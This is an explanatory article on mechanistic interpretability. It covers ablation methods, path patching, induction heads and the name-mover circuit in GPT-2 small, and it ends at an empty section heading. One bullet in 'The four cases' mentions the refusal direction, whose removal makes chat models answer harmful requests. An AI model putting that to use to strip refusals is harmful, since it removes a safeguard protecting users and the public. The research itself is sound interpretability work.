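# Behaviours traced to single components of transformers, and the conditions that made it possible

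## What it means to locate a behaviour by removing a part

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by inspecting and altering the numbers inside it while it runs. Much of this work aims at localisation, which means showing that a specific behaviour, such as repeating a phrase from earlier in a text, depends on a specific part of the network. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, distinguish this from explaining what the part computes. The usual evidence comes from ablation, in which researchers remove the part's contribution, run the network again and measure what has changed.

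Removing a part of a network is complicated because the network has no built-in way to turn off individual parts, and the remaining parts can behave differently once one is gone.

### The transformer as a running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

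Between input and output, the model gives each token position a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's initial vector plus everything that earlier layers have added.

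Attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) do the adding. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. It computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then applies a fixed linear map that determines what information it copies from there. The heads in a layer work in parallel and add their results independently. An MLP is the feed-forward part of a layer and works on one position at a time, so it can use information from earlier in the text only after a head has copied it to the current position.

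Researchers have studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, heavily because it is small. It has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, so its final residual stream is the sum of 144 head outputs, 12 MLP outputs and the initial vector. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) bases its search for the parts that matter on this sum.

One last linear map turns the final residual stream into logits. Since a linear map of a sum is the sum of the maps, each logit splits into contributions:

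logit of a token = (1/σ) × (contribution of component 1 + contribution of component 2 + …)

Just before the last map, the model rescales the vector by σ, a measure of the vector's overall size that depends on all the components. The split of the score into contributions from each component is therefore exact only if σ is held at its value from the intact run, as *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) does. With σ fixed, it makes sense to ask how much a particular head added to the score for a particular word.

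Researchers often track the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and subtracted the score for "John" from the score for "Mary". The difference averaged 3.56. On a single prompt, a difference of that size means "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The subtraction cancels anything that raises both scores equally, so it isolates the choice between the two names. But it doesn't show how probable other answers are, and the correct name received only 49% of the probability on average.

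Directions in the residual stream, as well as components, are candidates for localisation. A direction is a fixed line through the vector space, and the residual stream's position along it may represent a property of the text. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no reason for a meaningful direction to line up with a single coordinate. Many components can also add to the same direction.

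### What to put in a component's place

An ablated head still has to output something, because later layers take a vector as input. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) states that a transformer has no null value for a component's output.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Zero is an arbitrary value, even though using it looks like simply removing the component. Suppose a head adds nearly the same large vector on every prompt, with a small variation that carries the information. The later layers were trained with the large constant always present in the residual stream. Zeroing the head removes both the constant and the information, so the model may fail because the constant is missing, even if the information didn't matter. Wang and colleagues suspected this problem and found zero ablation noisy in practice.

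Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts, so that only the variation across those prompts is removed. The choice of prompts matters a good deal. They averaged over contrast prompts, which match the originals except for the information the task needs, with three unrelated names instead of two names with one repeated. An average over the original prompts would have preserved the fact that some name occurs twice, which the model uses to find the answer.

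Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its value on another prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the main argument for it, that zeros and averages push the model further from any state it could actually reach. If the other prompt is a contrast prompt, the experiment also becomes more specific. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running a model on "The Colosseum is in" and inserting values from "The Louvre is in", which picks out the parts that deal with the landmark. Values from an Italian version of the sentence would instead pick out the parts that deal with the language. The result always concerns the difference between two prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the set of prompts as part of the definition of the behaviour, since a localisation that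 holds on one set may fail on another.

The measured effect of removing a component depends on what replaces its output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement does harm. It deletes information the model needed, and it can also "spoof" later layers by giving them a value that indicates a different input or conflicts with the other values they receive. To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant output that does the least damage. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so any damage beyond this minimum must come from spoofing.

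On the Mary-and-John task, replacing the output of the median component of GPT-2 small with the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured by a standard ablation of such a component therefore comes from the disturbance caused by the replacement value. The ratios may well differ for the few components that perform the task, but these figures are a good reason to distrust small ablation effects.

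Removing parts can also mislead in the other direction, by making a circuit (a subset of components claimed to carry out a task) look more capable than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* describes a test in which only the circuit keeps its normal outputs and the outputs of all other components are replaced. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were resampled values. Zeros inflate the result because much of what a model adds at a position lowers the score of the token it ends up predicting, and zeroing everything outside the circuit removes that opposition.

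### Removing a direction

To remove a direction one leaves every component in place and flattens the residual stream along a line. If r is a vector of length 1 along the direction and x is the residual stream, then x · r (multiply matching entries, add up the products) measures how far x extends along r, and the projection

x − (x · r) r

subtracts exactly that much.

In a residual stream with only two numbers, the direction r = (0.6, 0.8) might encode whether a text is in French. If a French sentence gives x = (2, 11), its extent along r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 11 = 10, so the projection subtracts 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8) and leaves (−4, 3). If the English version gives (−1, 7), its extent along r is 5, and subtracting (3, 4) also leaves (−4, 3). The two sentences now have identical vectors, so no later layer can distinguish them. The projection does not change anything encoded at right angles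 to r. In a real model, a later component could write the feature back, so researchers have to apply the projection at many layers to remove it.

However, the projection again uses an arbitrary zero. French sat at 10 and English at 5, so a neutral value would be 7.5, but the projection sets the extent to 0. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes a scale on which the value on the original prompt is +1, the value on its matched opposite is −1 and the midpoint is 0. On that scale the projection takes the French sentence to −3, well past English at −1.

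In their own experiments, on true-or-false judgements in four chat-tuned models, they altered directions that single neurons write. The contributions of later parts changed almost linearly with the dose between −1 and +1, and levelled off beyond −1. Pushing a projection far outside its natural range deletes the information, but the effect may not show how the model uses the feature in ordinary text. Adding back a constant amount of r, here 7.5 × (0.6, 0.8), can avoid this overshoot, and is mean ablation applied to a direction.

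### Direct and total effect

Suppose that a model's logit difference on some prompt is 4. Head A contributes 3, a later head B contributes 0.5, and everything else contributes 0.5. B also reads what A has written, and when A's signal is missing, B's contribution rises by 2.8. (The numbers are invented, though removing the name-mover heads from GPT-2 small produces something similar.)

Ablating component A and letting the model recompute everything after it reduces the logit difference from 4 to 3.8, so A's total effect is 0.2. A's direct effect, which is what it contributes to the output without passing through later components, is 3. Both numbers are correct, but the direct effect describes what makes up the intact model's answer, while the total effect describes what would happen if A stopped working.

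Path patching separates the two by replacing a component's output only along chosen routes through the model. Wang and colleagues introduced it, and their version works as follows. They record the activations on the original prompt and on a contrast prompt. They run the original again with A's output taken from the contrast prompt and every other head frozen at its recorded value, and note what reaches the chosen receiver, which may be the final output or another head. In a last run they give the receiver that value and let everything after it recompute. For the invented example, with a replacement for A that contributes nothing to the logit difference, the possible experiments come out like this:

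| Where A's output changes | A | B | Rest | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (intact model) | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | – |
| Everywhere (ordinary ablation) | 0 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.8 | −0.2 |
| Only on the route from A to the output | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −3.0 |
| Only on the route from A to B | 3 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 6.8 | +2.8 |

The last row would be baffling on its own, because damaging A's signal to B makes the answer stronger. Read with the other rows, it accounts for the missing 2.8.

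The meaning of "direct" varies slightly between studies. Wang and colleagues froze the other heads but let the MLPs recompute, so their direct route from a head to the output may run through MLPs. Hanna and colleagues treat each MLP as a separate step in the route. McGrath and colleagues hold everything else fixed. A head that acts mainly through an MLP would score high on the first definition and low on the other two.

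### Necessity and sufficiency

A part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when researchers remove the part. It is sufficient if the behaviour appears when they keep only that part, or add it where it was missing. To test whether the French direction is sufficient, researchers would add 5 × (0.6, 0.8) to the English vector (−1, 7) to get (2, 11), then check whether the model now continues in French.

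Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other, and Heimersheim and Nanda show why with an AND gate and an OR gate. If an output needs both X and Y (AND), removing either one breaks it, but restoring X alone when both are missing does not repair it. If the output needs only one of the two (OR), restoring either is enough, and removing only one does no harm. Heads A and B are close to the OR case. Removing A worsens performance by 0.2 and removing B by 0.5, but removing both worsens it by 3.5, so a researcher who ablated heads one at a time would have dismissed the pair.

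Sufficiency tests can also mislead, because late parts pass them easily. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's toy cases, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output brings the answer back, because that output already reflects the information the head copied.

A part may be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, ablating the circuit hurt performance more than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. But ablating a different task's circuit hurt nearly as much as ablating the task's own. The gap was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. The circuits for different tasks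 consisted largely of the same MLPs. A claim to have located a behaviour therefore needs to show that removing the part impairs that behaviour, and to check the effect on other behaviours.

### The four cases

Researchers often cite four results as proof that localisation can succeed.

- Induction heads, in the account of Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, work with a head in an earlier layer to continue a repeated sequence, so that after A, B and a second A the model predicts B.
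- Name-mover heads in GPT-2 small copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence about Mary and John, as the last stage of a circuit of 26 heads.
- The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, uses a group of late MLPs, supplied by attention heads, to favour end years later than the start year in sentences about how long a war lasted.
- The refusal direction is a single direction, present across many layers of chat models, whose removal makes them answer harmful requests that they would otherwise decline.

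"Single component" loosely describes a pair of heads, a few heads out of 26, a block of MLPs and a line in vector space. How cleanly did researchers isolate these mechanisms, and what made that possible when attempts to isolate so much else in transformers have failed?

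## Induction heads

Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If "cat" followed "blue" earlier in a text, they raise the score of "cat" when "blue" occurs again. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, and used its weights to work out how the heads operate.

### Why one head is not enough

Where an attention head copies from and what it copies are separate matters, and a different matrix governs each. Let x_i be the residual stream at the current position i, and x_j the residual stream at a position j that is no later than i. The query-key matrix W_QK produces an attention score for the pair,

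s(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

and the softmax function turns the scores for all available positions into weights a(i, j) that add up to 1. The output-value matrix W_OV determines what the head then adds at the current position:

output at i = sum over j of a(i, j) × W_OV x_j

In the first layer, the vector at each position contains only that position's token and perhaps its place in the text, so the attention score for a pair of positions can depend only on that information. To attend from the second "blue" to "cat", a head would have to use the fact that "blue" came just before "cat", which the vector at "cat" does not yet contain.

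A one-layer model is therefore limited to a cruder kind of copying. Its heads attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly follow the current one and raise the scores of those tokens, whether or not they followed it earlier in the text. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads did a significant amount of copying. Because the two matrices are separate, a single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of the erroneous "keep … in bay".

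### The two-head algorithm

A second layer removes the limitation because its heads read vectors that the first layer has changed. The sequence "blue cat red hat blue" is an example.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head gives nearly all its weight to the position just before the current one. At "cat" it copies "blue", and writes it into a part of the vector separate from the part that holds "cat" itself.
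2. In the second layer, the induction head's query-key matrix compares the current token, the second "blue", with the previous-token information at every position. Only the position of "cat" matches, so it receives most of the weight.
3. The induction head's output-value matrix copies "cat" from that position to the current one, in a form that raises the logit of "cat".

With an invented score of 6 for a match and 0 otherwise, the weights come out like this:

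| Position | Token | Previous token, as written by the first layer | Score from the second "blue" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | none | 0 | 0.2% |
| 2 | cat | blue | 6 | 99.0% |
| 3 | red | cat | 0 | 0.2% |
| 4 | hat | red | 0 | 0.2% |
| 5 | blue | hat | 0 | 0.2% |

The matrices show the same thing. Let E(t) be the initial vector of token t, and P the output-value matrix of the previous-token head. After the first layer, the vector at position j is roughly E(t_j) + P E(t_{j−1}). Putting this into the formula for the attention score gives, among other terms,

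E(t_i)ᵀ W_QK P E(t_{j−1})

which compares the current token with the token before position j. The algorithm works if this term is large whenever those two tokens are the same. Nothing in it refers to particular words, so the rule "A, B, …, A, therefore B" holds even for pairs that never occurred in training. When there is no match, the induction heads in this model put their weight on a special token at the start of the text and add almost nothing.

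Elhage and colleagues checked both halves of this account in the weights. A matrix that matches or copies tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues (the factors by which it scales vectors whose direction it preserves), while a random matrix has about as many negative as positive. All the induction heads in their model were near the positive extreme for both matching and copying. They treat this as strong evidence but not proof, because some matrices with only positive eigenvalues lower the scores of tokens they should copy.

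Researchers at Redwood Research tested the account more directly on their own two-layer models. Adam Scherlis describes the test in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. They replaced a head's attention weights with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, a pattern that attends only to the previous token avoided 99% of the increase. For the induction head, a pattern that covers only exact matches and the first token avoided about 65%, and adding matches on the last two tokens avoided another 10%. The simple algorithm therefore leaves out about a quarter of the induction head's contribution, even in these very small models.

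The circuit is also slightly larger than a pair of heads. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug that had affected their diagram of which heads read from which, and the corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Some models produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that in GPT-2 the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head then shifts that position forward by one and copies from there.

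### A definition by behaviour

Reading an algorithm off the weights is much harder in large models with MLPs. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by what they do on a sequence of random tokens that repeats. A head qualifies if it has two properties:

- Prefix matching: at each token, the head gives weight to positions that come right after earlier occurrences of that token.
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of whatever token it gives weight to.

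The test needs random tokens because a simpler copying head could pass it on ordinary text. In "blue cat … blue", a head might favour "cat" only because "cat" often occurs with colour words.

Both properties come in degrees, so researchers score them. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give a clean formula for the prefix-matching side, which they call the induction score. The prompt is a list of N tokens followed by the same list again, and the score is

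I = 1/(N − 1) × sum of a(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

Position i − N + 1 is the one just after the earlier occurrence of the token at i. If the list "blue cat red hat" (N = 4) is repeated, the second "blue" is at position 5, and the formula takes the head's attention weight from there to position 2, which is "cat". If the three relevant weights were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the head's score would be their average, 0.8. A head that always put all its weight on the right position would score 1.

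Olsson and colleagues' copying score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much of the total increase in logits goes to the token the head attends to. It matters as a separate check because, in their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads scored well on prefix matching but below zero on copying. These heads attend to the token that would continue the pattern and make it less likely. Most later studies select heads by prefix matching alone, so they may include some of these.

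### Knocking out the heads in small models

Olsson and colleagues had a larger claim in view than the repetition of random tokens. They wanted to know whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, by which they mean that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than early ones. They measured it as

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A more negative score means more in-context learning. In nearly all their trained models with more than one layer it came to about −0.4, which means that the real token typically gets about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

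The measure is crude because it covers only the span from token 50 to token 500. The large model gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, so a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters score about the same.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models with 1 to 40 layers and ran more than 50,000 ablations. They ablated only the small models, which had up to six layers, and repeated the ablations on snapshots from throughout training. Each ablation removed one head. They first ran the model and recorded every head's attention weights, then ran it again with the chosen head's output set to zero and all other heads' attention weights fixed at their recorded values.

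An ablation that freezes the attention weights can show that the induction head's copying matters, but it mostly misses the previous-token head. That head affects where the induction head copies from, and freezing the attention weights preserves this effect even when the head is ablated. The evidence that the two heads work together comes from analysis of the model's weights and from experiments like Redwood's.

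In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning, on this measure, came from induction heads. Removing most of the other heads improved the score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge of language or the context, so damaging the general knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute. Two exceptions remain unexplained. One head in the six-layer attention-only model had a large effect without being an induction head, and one induction head in the six-layer model with MLPs changed the score in the wrong direction.

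Ablation suited the attention-only models because their induction heads sit in the last layer. No later component can compensate for their loss, so their direct and total effects are nearly the same. Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Zeroing a head can disrupt an MLP that did not depend on the head's information, and if an MLP can work with either of two heads, ablating them one at a time hides the importance of both.

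Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence, which also includes correlations during training and inspection of individual heads:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

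"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" provides no causal evidence for large models because it reports no ablations on the full-scale models. The compute needed for ablations grows faster than model size, since a larger model has more heads to remove and each test run takes more compute.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" offers two kinds of evidence for large models: induction heads form suddenly, at the same time as in-context learning, and a few heads show the behaviour in more complex tasks. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that qualified as an induction head on random tokens also attended to the right words when translating between English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier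 lines of the correct type. These heads seem to match similar text as well as identical text. The examples show where the heads copied from, but nobody removed the heads to test whether the model still got the answers right.

### Ablations in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran the missing kind of experiment on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Unlike Olsson and colleagues, they measured few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model solves a new example of a task when the prompt contains several solved ones.

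They ranked the heads by prefix matching and removed the top 1% or 3% (about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B), replacing each head's output with its average over unrelated English text. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, to rule out differences caused by some layers mattering more than others.

In one task, the model had to label four-letter strings "Foo" if they repeat a pair (X H X H) and "Bar" if they are random. In another, it had to give one label to a fruit followed by an animal and the other to a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The examples never included the fruit or other first word from the question, so literal matching on that word could not supply the answer. With ten examples, the accuracies in per cent were as follows, where guessing gives 50:

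| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

In most rows, removing induction heads hurts performance much more than removing random heads, a difference that is hard to explain by general damage. The number of heads that must be removed to break a task varies a lot, though. Removing ten induction heads brought Llama close to chance on the letters but barely affected its performance on the word pairs. InternLM2-20B stayed well above chance on both tasks with about 69 heads removed.

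Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that the induction account predicts, from each token to the tokens that had followed similar ones. This tested the mechanism as well as the heads. In Llama, blocking the pattern in the top 3% of heads lowered accuracy on the letters to 58.7%, close to the effect of removing the heads. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern lowered accuracy to 61.2%, compared with 72.5% when the heads were removed. They take this as evidence that the heads depend heavily on the pattern. Blocking may also do more harm because attention weights have to add up to 1, so a blocked head copies from other tokens and passes misleading information to later layers, whereas a head replaced with its average does not.

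Results on ordinary language tasks are less consistent. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improve accuracy over none, and how much of that improvement is lost when heads are removed. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, removing the top 1% of Llama's heads eliminated 63.8% of the improvement, compared with 11.8% for random heads. For the sentiment of film reviews, the loss was 113%, meaning the examples now slightly reduced accuracy. On a hate-speech dataset, removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random heads.

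Repeated sequences are easy for an induction head because each token has only one successor to copy. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, made the task harder by building sequences from shuffled blocks such as "b c a" and "c b a". Because "c" is followed by "a" in one block and "b" in the other, a head has to distinguish between earlier occurrences of "c". They found that some induction heads in the later layers of Qwen2.5 models get better at this over the sequence, while those in earlier layers spread their attention over all past successors.

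Saanum and colleagues zeroed all the induction heads at once. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect. The model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but remained better than chance. They also found heads outside the induction group that give weight to the right successor. These heads may explain why the larger model stayed above chance, though the researchers did not test this.

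In a follow-up experiment on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers removed a previous-token head in the layer just before one of the induction heads. The induction head still found successors, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the one from the right block. If the two heads worked as a fixed pair, it should have stopped finding successors. Presumably other heads also supply the identity of the previous token, and the removed head also carried information about the wider context.

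To study how models recall a list in order, Bajaj and colleagues gave models of 7 to 9 billion parameters 500 common words in random order, then repeated one word from the middle of the list. They averaged the probabilities of the next word over 5,000 shuffles. The intact models, apart from Llama-3.1-8B and the base version of Mistral-7B, favoured the word that had come right after the repeated one. When the number of induction heads removed rose from 1 to 100, the probability of that word fell from 4.3% to 1.4% in the chat-tuned version of Mistral, from 0.42% to 0.02% in Qwen2.5 and from 0.35% to 0.16% in Gemma 2. Removing random heads instead usually raised it. This resembles Olsson and colleagues' finding that in-context learning improves when other heads are missing, and it suggests that some heads in an intact model reduce copying.

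The decline was gradual and uneven. Gemma's figure fell to 0.07% after 40 heads were removed, then rose again as more were removed. Removing induction heads from only the upper or lower half of the layers had less effect than removing the same number across all layers, so in models of this size the behaviour is spread over many heads at many depths. In a further experiment, Llama and Qwen were given ten lists of 14 letters, with each of the first nine followed by a copy, and had to reproduce the tenth. Removing induction heads again hurt performance more than removing random heads.

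The scores behind this ranking look odd, however. Bajaj and colleagues report an average induction score of 0.34 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, with a standard deviation of only 0.05, and observe that most heads score alike. Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads reached 0.3 in Llama-3-8B, a closely related model. Either the two calculations differ in a way the formula does not show, or the models differ much more than expected. If most heads do score alike, the top 100 are a fairly arbitrary group, and the gradual decline is weaker evidence of how widely induction is spread.

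### Induction heads or function-vector heads?

Few-shot prompts do not always contain the answer. After "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model should continue with "small", which is not in the prompt, so a head that copies tokens cannot supply it. The main alternative explanation is function-vector heads, whose outputs add up to a vector that represents the task, here giving the opposite of a word. Later layers apply this vector to the new word. Bajaj and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt, among others, for the view that few-shot learning can also rely on such vectors, especially in more abstract settings, and they limit their own claim to in-order recall.

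The ablations in larger models don't settle how much induction heads contribute to few-shot learning, partly because of the tasks used. The tasks with "Foo" and "Bar" labels, repeated blocks and lists of words all put the right answer somewhere in the prompt, so they test copying well but may overstate its share in few-shot learning as a whole. The older evidence from small models uses a different measure, the loss at token 500 of an ordinary text, which depends heavily on names and phrases that recur. Induction heads could produce most of the improvement in that loss even if function-vector heads are mainly responsible for performance when a prompt sets a task by example.

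The control condition of random heads does not help much either, because a random head probably matters little for any given task. Induction heads can easily matter more than random heads without mattering more than function-vector heads. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that their experiments cannot show whether induction heads are the only mechanism involved.

Some heads may also belong to both groups. The translating head in the 13-billion-parameter model both copied random tokens and did something more abstract. Crosbie and Shutova recount that Bansal and colleagues, using a 66-billion-parameter model, found some overlap between the heads that matter most for language tasks and those with high prefix-matching scores. Ablating a head that plays both roles cannot show which role the task needed. A fair comparison would set the shared heads aside, remove each group separately, and include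 tasks whose answers the model cannot copy from the prompt.

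## Name-mover heads in indirect-object identification

GPT-2 small also finishes the sentence about Mary and John by copying, but induction alone would not produce the right word. After the second "John", the induction rule predicts "went", because "went" followed the first "John". To end the sentence correctly, the model has to copy a name several words later and choose the one that has occurred only once. Wang and colleagues traced this to three heads that write the name. These heads come at the end of a longer chain, in which earlier heads determine which name they write.

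### The task and its data

Wang and colleagues call the task indirect-object identification, after the grammatical role of the missing word. Each sentence names two people, repeats one name as the subject of a second clause, and stops just before the recipient's name. The researchers generated the sentences from 15 templates. Each template has two versions, one with the repeated name first in the opening pair and one with it second, so a model that always chose the earlier name would be right only half the time.

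The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Each is a single token, so sentences built from the same template line up word for word, and the researchers could average a head's output at each position.

They took these averages over the three-name contrast prompts, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". A name should still come next in these prompts, so the experiments show how the model chooses between names but reveal little about how it determines that the next word should be a name.

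The intact model preferred the right name to the wrong one on 99.3% of the prompts, and its logit difference averaged 3.56. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found nearly the same rate in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, with 884 errors in 100,000 prompts of their own. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a much lower accuracy, 79.7%, for the same model. The scoring may explain the gap, since it is harder to rank the right name above every other token than above one wrong name.

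### From the output back to three heads

Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the end of the sentence. They first used path patching to measure every head's direct effect on the logit difference. Only a few heads mattered much. Replacing the outputs of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference the most. (The first number in these labels is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.)

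A head can raise the score of "Mary" without copying the name from the sentence, so the researchers checked where the three heads attend and what they do with the information there. From the final "to", the heads gave the right name an average of 0.59 of their attention. The more attention a head gave to a name, the more it raised that name's score.

The researchers also used the weights to test whether the heads copy names. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's output-value matrix, and converted the result into logits. This simulates the head attending only to that name. The copy score is the share of cases in which that name has one of the five highest logits. All three heads scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. The researchers named the three heads name-mover heads based on this evidence.

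A head that copies names would copy "John" just as well. The copying test explains how the answer reaches the output, but not why the heads attend to "Mary" rather than "John".

### What steers the name movers

An attention score depends partly on the query, which the head computes from the vector at the current position, here "to". Wang and colleagues again used path patching, this time from each earlier head to the name movers' queries. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 stood out (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). When the researchers replaced all four heads' contributions, the name movers gave more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

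The researchers called these four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, the name that occurs twice. On average, the heads give 0.51 of their attention to the second "John". They copy information from there that changes the name movers' queries, lowering the attention score of the first "John".

The copied information could be a token signal, which would carry the name "John" itself and make the name movers avoid attending to it wherever it occurs. It could also be a position signal, which would carry the location of the first "John" and make them avoid that position whatever name is there. To separate the two, the researchers ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from a different sentence. The examples below illustrate the six conditions with the Mary-and-John sentence, but the logit differences are averages over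 many prompts.

| Source of the S-inhibition outputs | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John …, John gave | original | original | 3.55 |
| Alice and Tom …, Tom gave | original | unrelated | 2.45 |
| John and Mary …, Mary gave | original | inverted | 1.77 |
| John and Mary …, John gave | inverted | original | −0.99 |
| Tom and Alice …, Tom gave | inverted | unrelated | −1.96 |
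| Mary and John …, Mary gave | inverted | inverted | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal alone is enough to make the model prefer the wrong name, while inverting the token signal alone only halves the logit difference. With both inverted, the name movers attend to "John" and copy it, and the model prefers the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one. The two effects roughly add up:

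logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Here 1 stands for an original signal, −1 for an inverted one and 0 for an unrelated token signal. The formula differs from the six measured values by about 0.3 on average.

Wang and colleagues did not work out exactly what the position signal contains. The logit difference did not change when they took the S-inhibition outputs from sentences with a longer opening, so the signal does not depend on the absolute position of the names. They expected the signal to represent the distance between the two occurrences of "John".

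In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that split a layer's output into a small number of active directions. Researchers then try to interpret these directions from the texts that activate them. In layer 5, three directions had a notable effect on indirect-object identification. All three responded to repeated names, but they differed according to whether the name had previously appeared before or after "and".

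They tested this idea without the autoencoder, by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with values from altered sentences. One set of sentences had different names and extra text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where zeroing these outputs counts as 0%. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%. The signal thus seems to depend mostly on the word "and", which happens to occur between the names in every template.

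### Where the signals come from

The S-inhibition heads carry information about the first "John" but attend mainly to the second, so some earlier head must have moved that information there. Wang and colleagues traced this transfer to two pairs of heads.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which the researchers named duplicate-token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John", as induction heads would. The researchers confirmed on repeated sequences of random tokens that these two heads have both defining properties of induction heads, prefix matching and copying. They also found the previous-token heads that induction requires, 2.2 and 4.11, which store at the position of "went" the information that the previous word was "John".

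The output of the induction heads would ordinarily promote "went", but here the S-inhibition heads use it to locate the first "John". The researchers did not determine how the output is converted into information about position.

Experiments confirmed that the duplicate-token and induction heads supply mainly the position signal. Replacing their outputs with those they produce on sentences with the name in the other position did at least 88% as much damage as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Using sentences with a different repeated name in the same position did less than 8% as much. The token signal presumably comes from the second "John" itself, since its vector already contains the name.

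In an early version of the work, the researchers replaced the output of each ablated head with its average over the original prompts. Because those prompts all repeat a name, ablating the duplicate-token and induction heads seemed to have little effect, and the researchers nearly missed this part of the chain.

### Heads that lower the right answer

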